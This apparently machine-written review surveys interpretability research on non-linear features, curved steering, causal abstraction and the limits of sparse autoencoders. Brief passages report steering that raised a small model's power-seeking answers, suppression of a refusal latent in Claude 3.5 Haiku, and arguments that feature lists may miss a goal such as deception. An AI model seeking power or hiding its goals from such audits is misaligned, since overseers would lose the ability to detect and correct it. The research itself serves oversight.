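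A model can also avoid this limit by writing down its intermediate results. Once it has written "John Lennon", the name enters the first layer as part of the input text, so the model can use every layer to find his spouse.

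## What happens when a concept lies on a curve or in a non-linear code?

A test that looks for a single direction can miss a concept that the model represents and uses. A concept may need several dimensions together, as the day of the week does in some language models. A model may represent a number as a position on a curve that winds through several dimensions, as one Claude model does when it counts the characters in a line. Some small recurrent networks store a sequence in a form that mostly can't be decoded with weighted sums.

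### Days of the week on a circle

On a circle, Sunday and Monday can be neighbours, whereas placing the days in order along one direction would put them at opposite ends. If day k is at the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), then "two days later" is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, and the same rotation takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) distinguish a multi-dimensional feature from two ordinary features that happen to appear together by testing whether it is reducible. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates splits it into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, like breeds of dog. A circle doesn't split, because each coordinate nearly determines the other. Real activations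 meet these conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues turned the conditions into two scores.

Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of GPT-2 sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions and scored 1,000 groups. The days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th, and all three formed circles. The researchers found few other groups they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them.

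Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but got only 8 right, so having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

In the two larger models, they intervened on the activation vector at the word for the starting day:

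1. Train a linear probe that maps the vector's five main components to the day's point on a circle.
2. Move that point to another day.
3. Replace the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of the original day remains.

In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. Engels and colleagues also tested points inside and outside the circle in Mistral. The answer depended on the point's angle, as expected if the model uses the circular structure.

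A linear probe for one day still works on this circle. The dot product with Thursday's point is 1 for Thursday, 0.62 for Wednesday and Friday, and negative for the other four days, so a threshold of 0.8 always picks out Thursday. "Thursday" is therefore linearly separable, but it is not linearly accessible, because the best linear estimate of a feature that is 1 on Thursday and 0 otherwise explains only a third of the feature's variance.

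### Does a circle count as linear?

Olah's distinction between one-dimensional features and features that behave linearly was a response to this work. In the same Anthropic update, he explained that for a circle or any other curve to behave linearly, each point on it must lie on a ray from the origin. Moving outwards along the ray makes the feature stronger, and moving to a different ray changes its meaning. The GPT-2 circles fit this description. Their largest component measures intensity, so the days form something like a cone, with weak versions near the tip.

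The feature must also add to others without disturbing them, which it can do if the plane of the circle is nearly perpendicular to the other features. A researcher who wants only Thursday can then treat Thursday's ray as an ordinary direction for probing or steering. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the sense that each lies in a small linear subspace, so the dispute was mostly about what "linear" means.

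It remains unclear whether to treat the days of the week as one circular feature or seven separate ones. Olah suggested that finding "midnight on Tuesday" represented at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday would favour a single continuous feature. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral with phrases such as "very late on Tuesday", and the day's vector moved towards the next day's.

### Counting characters along a curve

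Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To predict where a line breaks, a model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variance. Yet a linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can do well on such a curve for the same reason that height tells you how far you have climbed a spiral staircase, so a high R² isn't strong evidence that the count lies along a single direction.

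The other dimensions also affect the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues changed whether the model broke the line by replacing only the six-dimensional part of the vector with the average for another count. Removing the subspace had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break.

They explain the curve as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the counts distinguishable. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Putting all the counts along one direction would take only one, but neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so the vector for 150 would need to be very long. Normalization makes this worse by pushing the high counts close together.

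A curve can keep all the vectors the same length and still separate them. A circle of radius 1 has a length of about 6.3. The six-dimensional curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t) / √3

also stays at a distance of 1 from the origin, but its length is about 13.6. The same 150 counts would be 2.2 times as far apart on it.

In return, distant counts interfere with each other. On this curve, the dot product of two points falls from 1 to about −0.4 when t differs by 80 degrees, returns to about zero near 125 degrees, and then becomes negative again. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in Claude's vectors. Ripples also appeared when they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its near neighbours and repelling the rest. The simulation makes the compromise a plausible explanation for Claude's ripples, but it doesn't show that Claude's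 curve is the best possible. Probes for the exact count had a typical error of five characters, so the early layers don't fully separate neighbouring counts.

The extra dimensions also help later layers. An attention head compares two tokens by applying linear maps to their vectors and taking a dot product. If the count and the line width were each a single number, the result would be essentially their product, which has no peak where the two are close. With curves, the head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before the rotation, the count and width vectors had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity was close to 1 when the count was just short of the width.

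One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so Claude combines several heads with different offsets. Claude uses a curve to make this comparison, but the final decision is linearly separable. Near the end of the model, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a classifier based on this boundary ranked a line break above another token 91 percent of the time.

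Building the curve also takes several heads, because a single head can't add curvature that its inputs lack. Gurnee and colleagues found that the output of each important head in the first layer lies almost along one ray, and that only the heads' combined output forms a curve. The combined output of five of these heads predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and that of 11 heads over two layers did so with an R² of 0.97.

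The exact shape may not carry over to other models or longer lines. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a fixed helix with three versions of a model and found that the helix explained only 18 to 34 percent of the variance over counts from 20 to 300. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

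### A memory in layers

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in one vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. Even the smallest network, with a width of 48, repeated 95 percent of sequences without error.

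The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the memory vector and assigned each rotated dimension to a position. They then replaced the dimensions for some positions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network's output changed only at those positions. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table shows the percentage of successful changes at each width.

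| Assumed code | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each token's position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Same direction, different size | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The last row tests what Csordás and colleagues call an onion representation. Each token is stored as a vector whose direction depends on the token and whose magnitude depends on its position. The network reads the largest vector, outputs its token, and receives that token back as the next input. It can then remove that vector from memory and read the next one.

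A single number is enough to show why linear readouts fail. Let each token be +1 or −1, and let the memory be

h = t₁ + t₂/2 + t₃/4.

The sign of h gives the first token. The second token is +1 when h is −0.75, −0.25, 1.25 or 1.75, but −1 when h is 0.25 or 0.75, so no single threshold on h separates its two values. The best linear estimate explains only 19 percent of the second token's variance. But if we know the first token is +1, we can subtract 1 from h, and the sign of the result gives the second token.

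Csordás and colleagues found the same pattern with probes on networks of width 64. Linear and MLP probes that had to read the whole sequence at once failed, while probes that removed one layer at a time succeeded. A larger MLP probe might still succeed at reading the whole sequence at once. In the example above, a sawtooth function like the one for unpacking warmth and formality gives the second token directly.

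With 30 symbols and nine positions, the onion code needs only 30 directions, while a linear code has to distinguish 270 combinations of symbol and position. Networks of the same size that didn't receive their own outputs back as inputs also solved the task, but with linear subspaces, so the small width doesn't force a network to use the onion code. The onion code depends on a decoder that can undo it step by step, so here the later computation helps determine how the network stores the information.

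It is less clear which definition of linearity this code breaks. In the example, each token at each position contributes a fixed vector, and the memory is the sum of these vectors, which is what Garg and colleagues call linear representation. But the code is not linearly accessible. It meets Olah's requirement that features combine by addition, but not his requirement that a larger vector mean a stronger feature. Doubling t₂/2 gives t₂, which is how the network would store that token in the first position, so a larger vector means an earlier token. Csordás and colleagues regard the code as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis.

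Changing a token in memory also takes only addition. The successful intervention added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for the position. It also worked in the large networks, which have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. The failure of the linear interventions in the small networks is stronger evidence for one.

Onion codes work well when the network reads its memory in a fixed order, but are much less useful when it needs to look up items in any order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could also learn onion codes, since large models have far more features than dimensions, but they didn't test this.

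### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, adding a fixed vector may move the activations away from those the model normally produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering along a curve with steering in a straight line.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the output probabilities. These also form a loop, because a model that answers "Friday" gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday. They measured distance along the output curve by adding up the Hellinger distances, ‖√p − √q‖/√2, between neighboring distributions p and q.

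The first two columns of numbers below show how strongly distances between activations correlated with distances along the output curve. The last two show how far the outputs deviated from that curve during steering, where lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
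| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve in Llama must bend in more complicated ways than a perfect circle to produce the lower figure for weekdays. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle have only three different distances between them, and the straight-line distances correlate with the distances around the circle at 0.99.

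When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they steered in a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single answer.

A circle explains part of this. Suppose each day's logit is proportional to the dot product of the vector with that day's point on the circle. Tuesday or Wednesday then has the highest logit for two thirds of the path around the circle from Monday to Thursday, but for only 29 percent of the straight line. Halfway along the line, the vector is also less than a quarter of its original length, so Tuesday's and Wednesday's logits are much closer to those of the other days. But Tuesday and then Wednesday still have the highest logit along the line,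 so the jumps that skip days must come from the more complicated shape of the real curve or from the layers that follow.

Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. For weekdays, the path they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24.

Layer 28 is only four layers from the end of the model, and the averages group activations by correct answer, so some resemblance between activations and outputs is expected. The steering results are harder to explain this way, but they cover only concepts whose values have a known order and appear directly in the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues leave concepts such as refusal and sycophancy to future work.

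In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried curved steering on behaviour of this kind. Their method maps activations into a space of polynomial combinations, takes a straight step there, and maps the result back, so the step bends in the original space.

Raval and colleagues first tested the curved method on artificial data, with two classes of points on patches of a sphere. When the curvature was low, the curved and straight methods did about equally well. As the curvature increased, straight steps carried the points further from the sphere, and at high curvature, curved steps carried them only about a third as far from it. But they increased the curvature by shrinking the sphere, which also brought the classes closer together. A straight step of a given length therefore overshoots its target by more, which may explain part of the gap.

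The results on language models were mixed. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, curved steering raised the probability of choosing a power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. But straight steering raised the model's rudeness score by 85.7 points out of 100, compared with 26.1 for curved steering. Across eight traits in two small models, curved steering did better in ten comparisons, worse in five and the same in one.

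Raval and colleagues link its successes to curvature in the activations, which they estimated with a second network that compresses and rebuilds them. They took two compressed points, measured the shortest path between them by how much the rebuilt activations change along it, and divided that length by the straight-line distance between the points. A ratio far from 1 doesn't prove that the activations curve, because the second network could also change the ratio by stretching every distance equally. It is therefore uncertain how much of the improvement comes from following a curve.

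### If any map is allowed

Circles and onion codes are reasons to look for non-linear features as well as linear ones. But a method flexible enough to find every possible code can also find structure that the model doesn't use.

The problem is clearest in causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger (2025) uses it to describe many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and steering. Suppose the proposed algorithm for line breaking computes the number of characters remaining, then compares it with the length of the next word. A researcher looks for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then takes the part for "characters remaining" from one text, swaps it into a run on another text, and maps the result back into activations. If the network uses the algorithm, its output should change exactly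 as the algorithm's would. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the fraction of swaps for which this happens.

Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under these conditions:

- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors.
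- For every possible output, some activation vector makes the remaining layers produce it.
- The network and the algorithm give the same outputs on ordinary inputs.
- The map is reversible and works on one layer at a time.

The conditions are mild because the map can supply a variable such as "characters remaining" even if the network never computed it. If every input has its own activation vector, the map can act as a lookup table that gives the algorithm's variables for each one. After a swap, the reverse map can return an activation vector that makes the later layers produce the required answer.

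Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. Non-linear maps reached over 80 percent accuracy with randomly initialized networks on a task about whether items are equal. With untrained language models, they reached 100 percent on a task of working out which of two named people receives something. They also succeeded with small trained models that can't do this task. These models don't meet the third condition, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

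Using only linear maps would miss the onion code, but allowing any map makes it possible to find any algorithm anywhere. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complicated a map should be. The MLP probes that read disc colours in the Othello model had a milder version of this problem, since they could compute the colours themselves.

One of their results was that simpler maps became enough for a perfect match as a language model trained. This suggests a partial check, which is to test a map on both the trained model and an untrained copy, as researchers do with probes. The comparison would identify a map powerful enough to succeed on both, but it wouldn't show that a simpler map had found the algorithm the model uses.

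Other replies restrict the maps in advance. The slides for *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* propose taking candidate variables from linguistic theory, such as rules about sounds and word formation. This narrows the choice of algorithms, but a sufficiently flexible map could still match a wrong one.

Wurgaft and colleagues propose restricting the maps by fitting a curve to activations the model produces naturally and using position along the curve as the variable. A smooth curve through seven averages has much less freedom than a lookup table, and steering can test the curve between those averages. The onion intervention has a similar advantage because it uses one set of token vectors and a simple formula for how their size changes with position. When Csordás and colleagues held that formula's growth terms fixed, accuracy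 on the width-64 networks fell from 87 to 21 percent.

Both approaches depend on knowing what structure to look for. The days have a familiar order, and Csordás and colleagues got the idea for the onion code from seeing the small networks' gates close gradually. Wurgaft and colleagues list fitting such curves without supervision as a goal for future work.

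## What do these limits mean for the reliability of feature-based interpretability?

Researchers who don't know what structure to look for often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because it needs no labels. But an SAE assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few fixed directions. That assumption can fail for a concept such as warmth if the layers before or after the one being studied have too little capacity.

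### How a shortage of capacity would look

Suppose the earlier layers have carried the clues about the weather to the word "was" but haven't combined them. An SAE would then find separate latents for melting ice cream, heavy coats and snow, but none for warmth. A linear probe could still add up the clues, but it would perform poorly if they interact, for example because melting ice cream is weaker evidence of warm weather in a heated kitchen. The black–white probe on the Othello model performed poorly for a similar reason.

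Suppose the earlier layers have computed the temperature and only the unembedding remains. To choose between "extreme" and "mild", the model needs a second direction that represents how far the temperature is from mild. An SAE might find a latent for this distance, which would activate on both blizzards and heatwaves. Someone who looked only at this latent might mistake it for a mixture of unrelated subjects.

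The forum post with the temperature example concludes that an SAE could find exactly the features a model uses and still be hard to interpret. Its author had been trying to reproduce an early SAE experiment, and had blamed latents that seemed meaningless on bugs, badly chosen settings or flaws in the method. If the post is right, some of these latents may accurately represent features the model uses.

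The post conjectures that shallow models need more directions per concept than deep ones. To test this, researchers would need to train models of different depths on the same text and count the directions each one uses for the same concepts. The available evidence is much less direct. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that one concept typically spreads over many SAE latents. For 17 concepts, the best-matching latent had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to 0.84 with the concept's own direction, so it accounted for 26 to 71 percent of that direction's squared length. This fits the idea that models use several directions per concept, but it doesn't compare models of different depths. Even a comparison of latent counts wouldn't settle the conjecture, because the count also depends on how researchers train the SAE.

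### Latents that go silent

An SAE can split a concept across latents even if the model represents it perfectly along one direction. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied hierarchical features, such as "starts with S" and "is the word *short*", where the second never occurs without the first. They found that the latent for the general feature often doesn't fire when the specific feature is present, which they called absorption.

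Two perpendicular directions of length 1 are enough to show why. Let w₁ stand for "starts with S" and w₂ for "short", so that the activation vector for "short" is w₁ + w₂. In the version of the argument in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the SAE has two latents and an adjustable number δ between 0 and 1:

- Latent 1 measures the activation with w₁ − δw₂ and adds back w₁.
- Latent 2 measures it with w₂ and adds back w₂ + δw₁.

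On the word "short", latent 1 has an activation of 1 − δ and latent 2 has an activation of 1. Their combined output is (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁, which equals w₁ + w₂ for every δ. But training also penalizes the sum of the activations, which is 2 − δ. Within this family of solutions, the penalty is smallest at δ = 1, where latent 1 has an activation of 0 on "short". Many SAEs require the directions they add back to have length 1. Latent 2's activation is then √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than the sum of 2 at δ = 0.

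The same thing happened in trained models. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", and a latent for that specific word fired instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S over other letters by more than 6 logits, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect vanished when Chanin and colleagues first removed the latent's component along a linear probe for S.

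The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The average rate reached about 35 percent and rose with the SAE's width and sparsity. These rates depend on thresholds set by hand, and the tests cover only the first letters of words. Absorption occurs in the example without superposition, and none of the SAEs matched a linear probe on the same activations. Absorption therefore comes from the sparsity penalty, not from a shortage of capacity.

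Splitting is harder to diagnose. A wide SAE may replace one latent with several narrower ones, such as separate latents for words that start with "l" and "L". This can reflect a real distinction in the model, but training can also favour splitting when no such distinction exists. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who drew points from two clusters in 100 dimensions. An SAE with 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on the training objective than the best SAE with two latents. The researchers also found a yes-or-no property in GPT-2 spread over at least ten latents.

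Three latents for warmth could therefore mean that the model uses three directions or that the SAE has split one. Researchers could check whether the latents affect later layers differently, or retrain the SAE from other random starting weights to see which latents reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that reappear carry most of the useful information, while the unstable ones tend to lie in subspaces that do reappear. A group of latents may thus be a more reliable finding than any single latent in it.

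Curved concepts also produce many latents, partly because of how the model itself represents them. An SAE that gives each latent a single direction has to cover a curve piece by piece. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAE latents in Llama-3.1-8B often respond to short stretches of a curve. Most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit of a year and others for the decade.

### What SAEs leave out

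Even very wide SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vector, which is the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the activation and tested it on 97,000 held-out tokens from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

The map explained 15 to 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A linear probe for the error's squared length did better, explaining 70 to 95 percent. The error would be this predictable if the SAE simply ignored some subspace, because its error there would be the part of the activation in that subspace, which is a linear function of the activation.

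Widening the SAE helps only up to a point. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the researchers fitted this formula for the share of variance that an SAE with w latents leaves unexplained:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708·w^(−0.317).

This gives 31 percent for 16,384 latents and 22 percent for about a million. The 18.6 percent that would remain at infinite width is an extrapolation. In the middle layers, the part of the error that no linear map predicts stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, with the number of active latents held fixed. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

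An SAE is a non-linear function, so its own mistakes can create error that no linear map predicts. The unpredictable part therefore doesn't necessarily represent non-linear concepts in the model. Engels and colleagues reduced this part only slightly by using a better procedure for choosing the latents' activations, and more by adding information from SAEs on earlier parts of the model. They suggest that the total error mixes features the SAE hasn't learned, dense activity that a sparse code can't capture, and errors the SAE introduces.

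The shortage of dimensions may explain some of the 18.6 percent floor, but nobody has measured how much. The shortage doesn't by itself imply the floor, because the bounds on interference concern how well a linear readout recovers feature values, while an SAE uses a non-linear encoder and is trained to reconstruct the activation vector. Both parts of the error raise the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

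### Wrong directions can score well

According to the forum post, true features can look meaningless. People can also see patterns in directions that have no meaning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people looked for a pattern in the sentences that most activated a direction in the language model BERT. They found one in 80 percent of the sets from single neurons and 82 percent of the sets from random directions, but in only 14 percent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Sentences that lie close together in the model's space tend to have something in common, so almost any direction will pick out sentences that seem to belong together.

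*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether standard scores for SAEs have the same weakness. The researchers began with artificial data so that they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, made about 20 features active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents.

When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each input, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while another design recovered only three out of 3,200.

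An SAE can reconstruct vectors well from the wrong directions because it has so many to choose from. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically accounts for more than a tenth of a vector's squared length, so twenty directions chosen one after another can account for most of it.

Capacity makes this test difficult. An SAE's encoder takes one weighted sum per latent and applies a threshold. Detecting 20 active features out of 3,200 this way requires a width of about 1,300, not 100, according to the earlier formula for yes-or-no readings on typical inputs. But TopK also uses one weighted sum per latent, and it found nearly every direction when features were equally common, so the other designs' failure in that case has more to do with how they train than with capacity.

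Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B with some of the SAEs' weights fixed at random values or kept close to them. These baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a written description predicts when a latent fires, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts, such as which country Paris is in.

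However, the "near-random" directions had more freedom to change than the name suggests. In the best version, each latent's rebuilding direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It could therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one. When the rebuilding directions couldn't move at all, the editing score fell to about 0.6. In Makelov and colleagues' test of controlling a known circuit with a few latents, SAEs with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones.

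These results are better evidence about the tests than about the model, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs in general.

### SAE probes and plain probes

If latents correspond to a model's concepts, they should help a probe learn from few or poor examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They compared probes on SAE latents with plain methods such as logistic regression, which fits a linear probe directly to the activations. They varied the number of examples, the class balance and the share of wrong labels, and on eight tasks they also tested the probes on a different kind of text.

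To imitate how a researcher would choose a method in practice, the study's researchers usually picked the best one for each task on validation data and then tested it on new data. Adding SAE probes to the options did not meaningfully improve results on average. Under normal conditions, SAE probes beat the plain methods on only 2.2 percent of the tasks. The figure rose to 19.6 percent when SAE probes could combine information from several tokens, but fell to 8.7 percent when plain probes could do so too.

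One failure shows how narrow a latent can be. A latent for the phrase "living room" scored English sentences with the phrase higher than those without it in 99 percent of pairs. On French translations of the same sentences, this fell to 64 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

SAE probes generally do worse than plain probes, but both use the same activation vectors, so upstream capacity can't explain the difference. The SAE loses information when it compresses those vectors into a few active latents. This doesn't show that plain probes are more faithful to the model, since they may find a direction the model never uses. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

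SAEs may be more useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for. *Position* (2025) recommends using them to discover unknown concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical text. It identified mislabelled sentences in a standard grammar dataset more accurately than a plain probe, though they found that plain probes could also reveal the labelling problem.

### Labels that fail to predict steering

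Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, then check the label by steering with the latent at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tried several strengths in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. One latent in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The table shows the share of answers that contained a disclaimer when they asked the model about its own nature.

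| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |

Adding the latent at a strength of 500 removed the disclaimers and made the model write like a contemplative philosopher. The disclaimers should not have disappeared if the latent simply produced them. Much of the steered text was repetitive, and only 12 of 96 answers passed a check for repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

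The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B. Subtracting a similar latent reduced the rate of disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent and made every answer speak as "we", with no loss of variety. Someone who saw only a label about disclaimers would expect the drop in disclaimers but not the switch to "we". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 latents in Qwen and found no further coherent switch. They attribute this to the text breaking down at the strengths needed to produce one, so the screen doesn't show how common such switches are.

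Non-linear later layers can explain why a direction has one effect at low strength and another at high strength, without appealing to a shortage of capacity or to the SAE's training. The latent's label can still correctly describe when the latent is active in ordinary text, but it may not describe what happens at strengths outside the range found in that text.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three latents together. Suppressing one of them at the same strength left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three sometimes produced text with the right layout and meaningless codes where the ingredients or parts should be. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount. It happened in none of 360 answers for five other groups of three latents, though suppressing those groups often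 damaged the text in other ways. Coupled latents would behave like this, and tests on one latent at a time would miss their joint role. But the experiment doesn't show that the later layers needed three directions to fill in the ingredients or parts.

### Six levels of claim

"The model has a feature for warmth" can mean several things, and each needs a different test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* distinguishes six levels:

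| Level | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations contain information about the feature | Some decoder predicts it better than a method that doesn't use the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A given kind of decoder can read its value | A decoder of that kind, such as a linear one, reaches an accuracy fixed in advance |
| 3. Identification | Researchers have found the feature's own direction | The direction recovered from activations matches the true one, apart from sign and scale |
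| 4. Substitution | The reconstruction can replace the activations | The model behaves the same after the replacement |
| 5. Causal use | The feature affects behaviour in the claimed way | Removing or steering it changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation captures how the model computes | It predicts the results of new interventions that researchers didn't use to build it |

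Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the levels below it. An SAE might reconstruct activations well enough for level 4 without finding the true directions. It can also find the right directions while its latents fail to detect the features. In artificial data, Bal found 22 features whose directions closely matched a latent's. Two of those latents never activated when their feature was present, and in a deliberately degraded SAE the number was as high as 17.

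Level 6 is the hardest to reach. Some methods explain a model's answer as a network of interacting latents and add the SAE's errors back in to keep the output the same. This can satisfy level 4, but part of the computation may still take place in the errors, which nobody has explained. Researchers at Anthropic judged that such networks gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

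A successful linear probe for warmth reaches level 2, but showing that the later layers use warmth requires an intervention at level 5. The concern in the forum post is that researchers could succeed at level 3 without understanding what they have found, because none of the six levels requires a feature to make sense to a person.

### Smith's case and the successes of linear tools

Some researchers have hoped to make models safe by listing all their features and checking each one. This would work only if the list were complete and every feature on it were understandable. Lewis Smith's argument against the strong feature hypothesis gives reasons to doubt that either requirement can be met.

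He argues that concepts have no natural smallest unit. "Dog" could be one feature, or each breed could have its own. Suppose a model stores colour and shape separately, with three possible values each. A wide SAE might learn nine latents for combinations such as "red circle" and "blue square", instead of the six that the model uses. With enough latents, it could even learn one for every training example. Adding latents can therefore lengthen the list of features without explaining the model better.

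Smith also argues that a system can contain knowledge without storing it in any particular place, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might choose a move because it has searched 200 moves ahead. The choice must appear somewhere, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. An animal can also behave in ways that spread its genes without representing that goal. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, there might be no direction representing the goal at any layer, however much capacity the model had.

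He supports this with an infinite regress argument. If a model could understand a chess position only by forming an internal picture of the board, something would then have to understand the picture. At some point the model must process the information without another representation of what it is doing.

This argument shows that some knowledge needn't be explicit, but it doesn't show which knowledge is explicit. A model may well represent deception explicitly even if it stores its grammar skills in some other way. In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong hypothesis is wrong, but he still thought SAEs could be useful for exploration.

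The best argument for linear tools is that they often work. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews a comparison by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Linear probes and differences between average activations were among the best ways to detect concepts, ahead of SAE latents. For steering, however, simple prompting scored 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combined the concept's presence with fluency and following instructions. This was well above the scores for the two linear methods, which were 0.24 for differences between average activations and 0.17 for SAE latents.

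A single latent can still have a large effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions in one set. When researchers added harmful intent to the questions, accuracy fell to 48 percent, and suppressing one latent for refusal raised it to 93 percent. They didn't report a broad test of what else the suppression changed.

Braun studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat to find ways to predict which ones can be steered reliably. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the average direction. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly.

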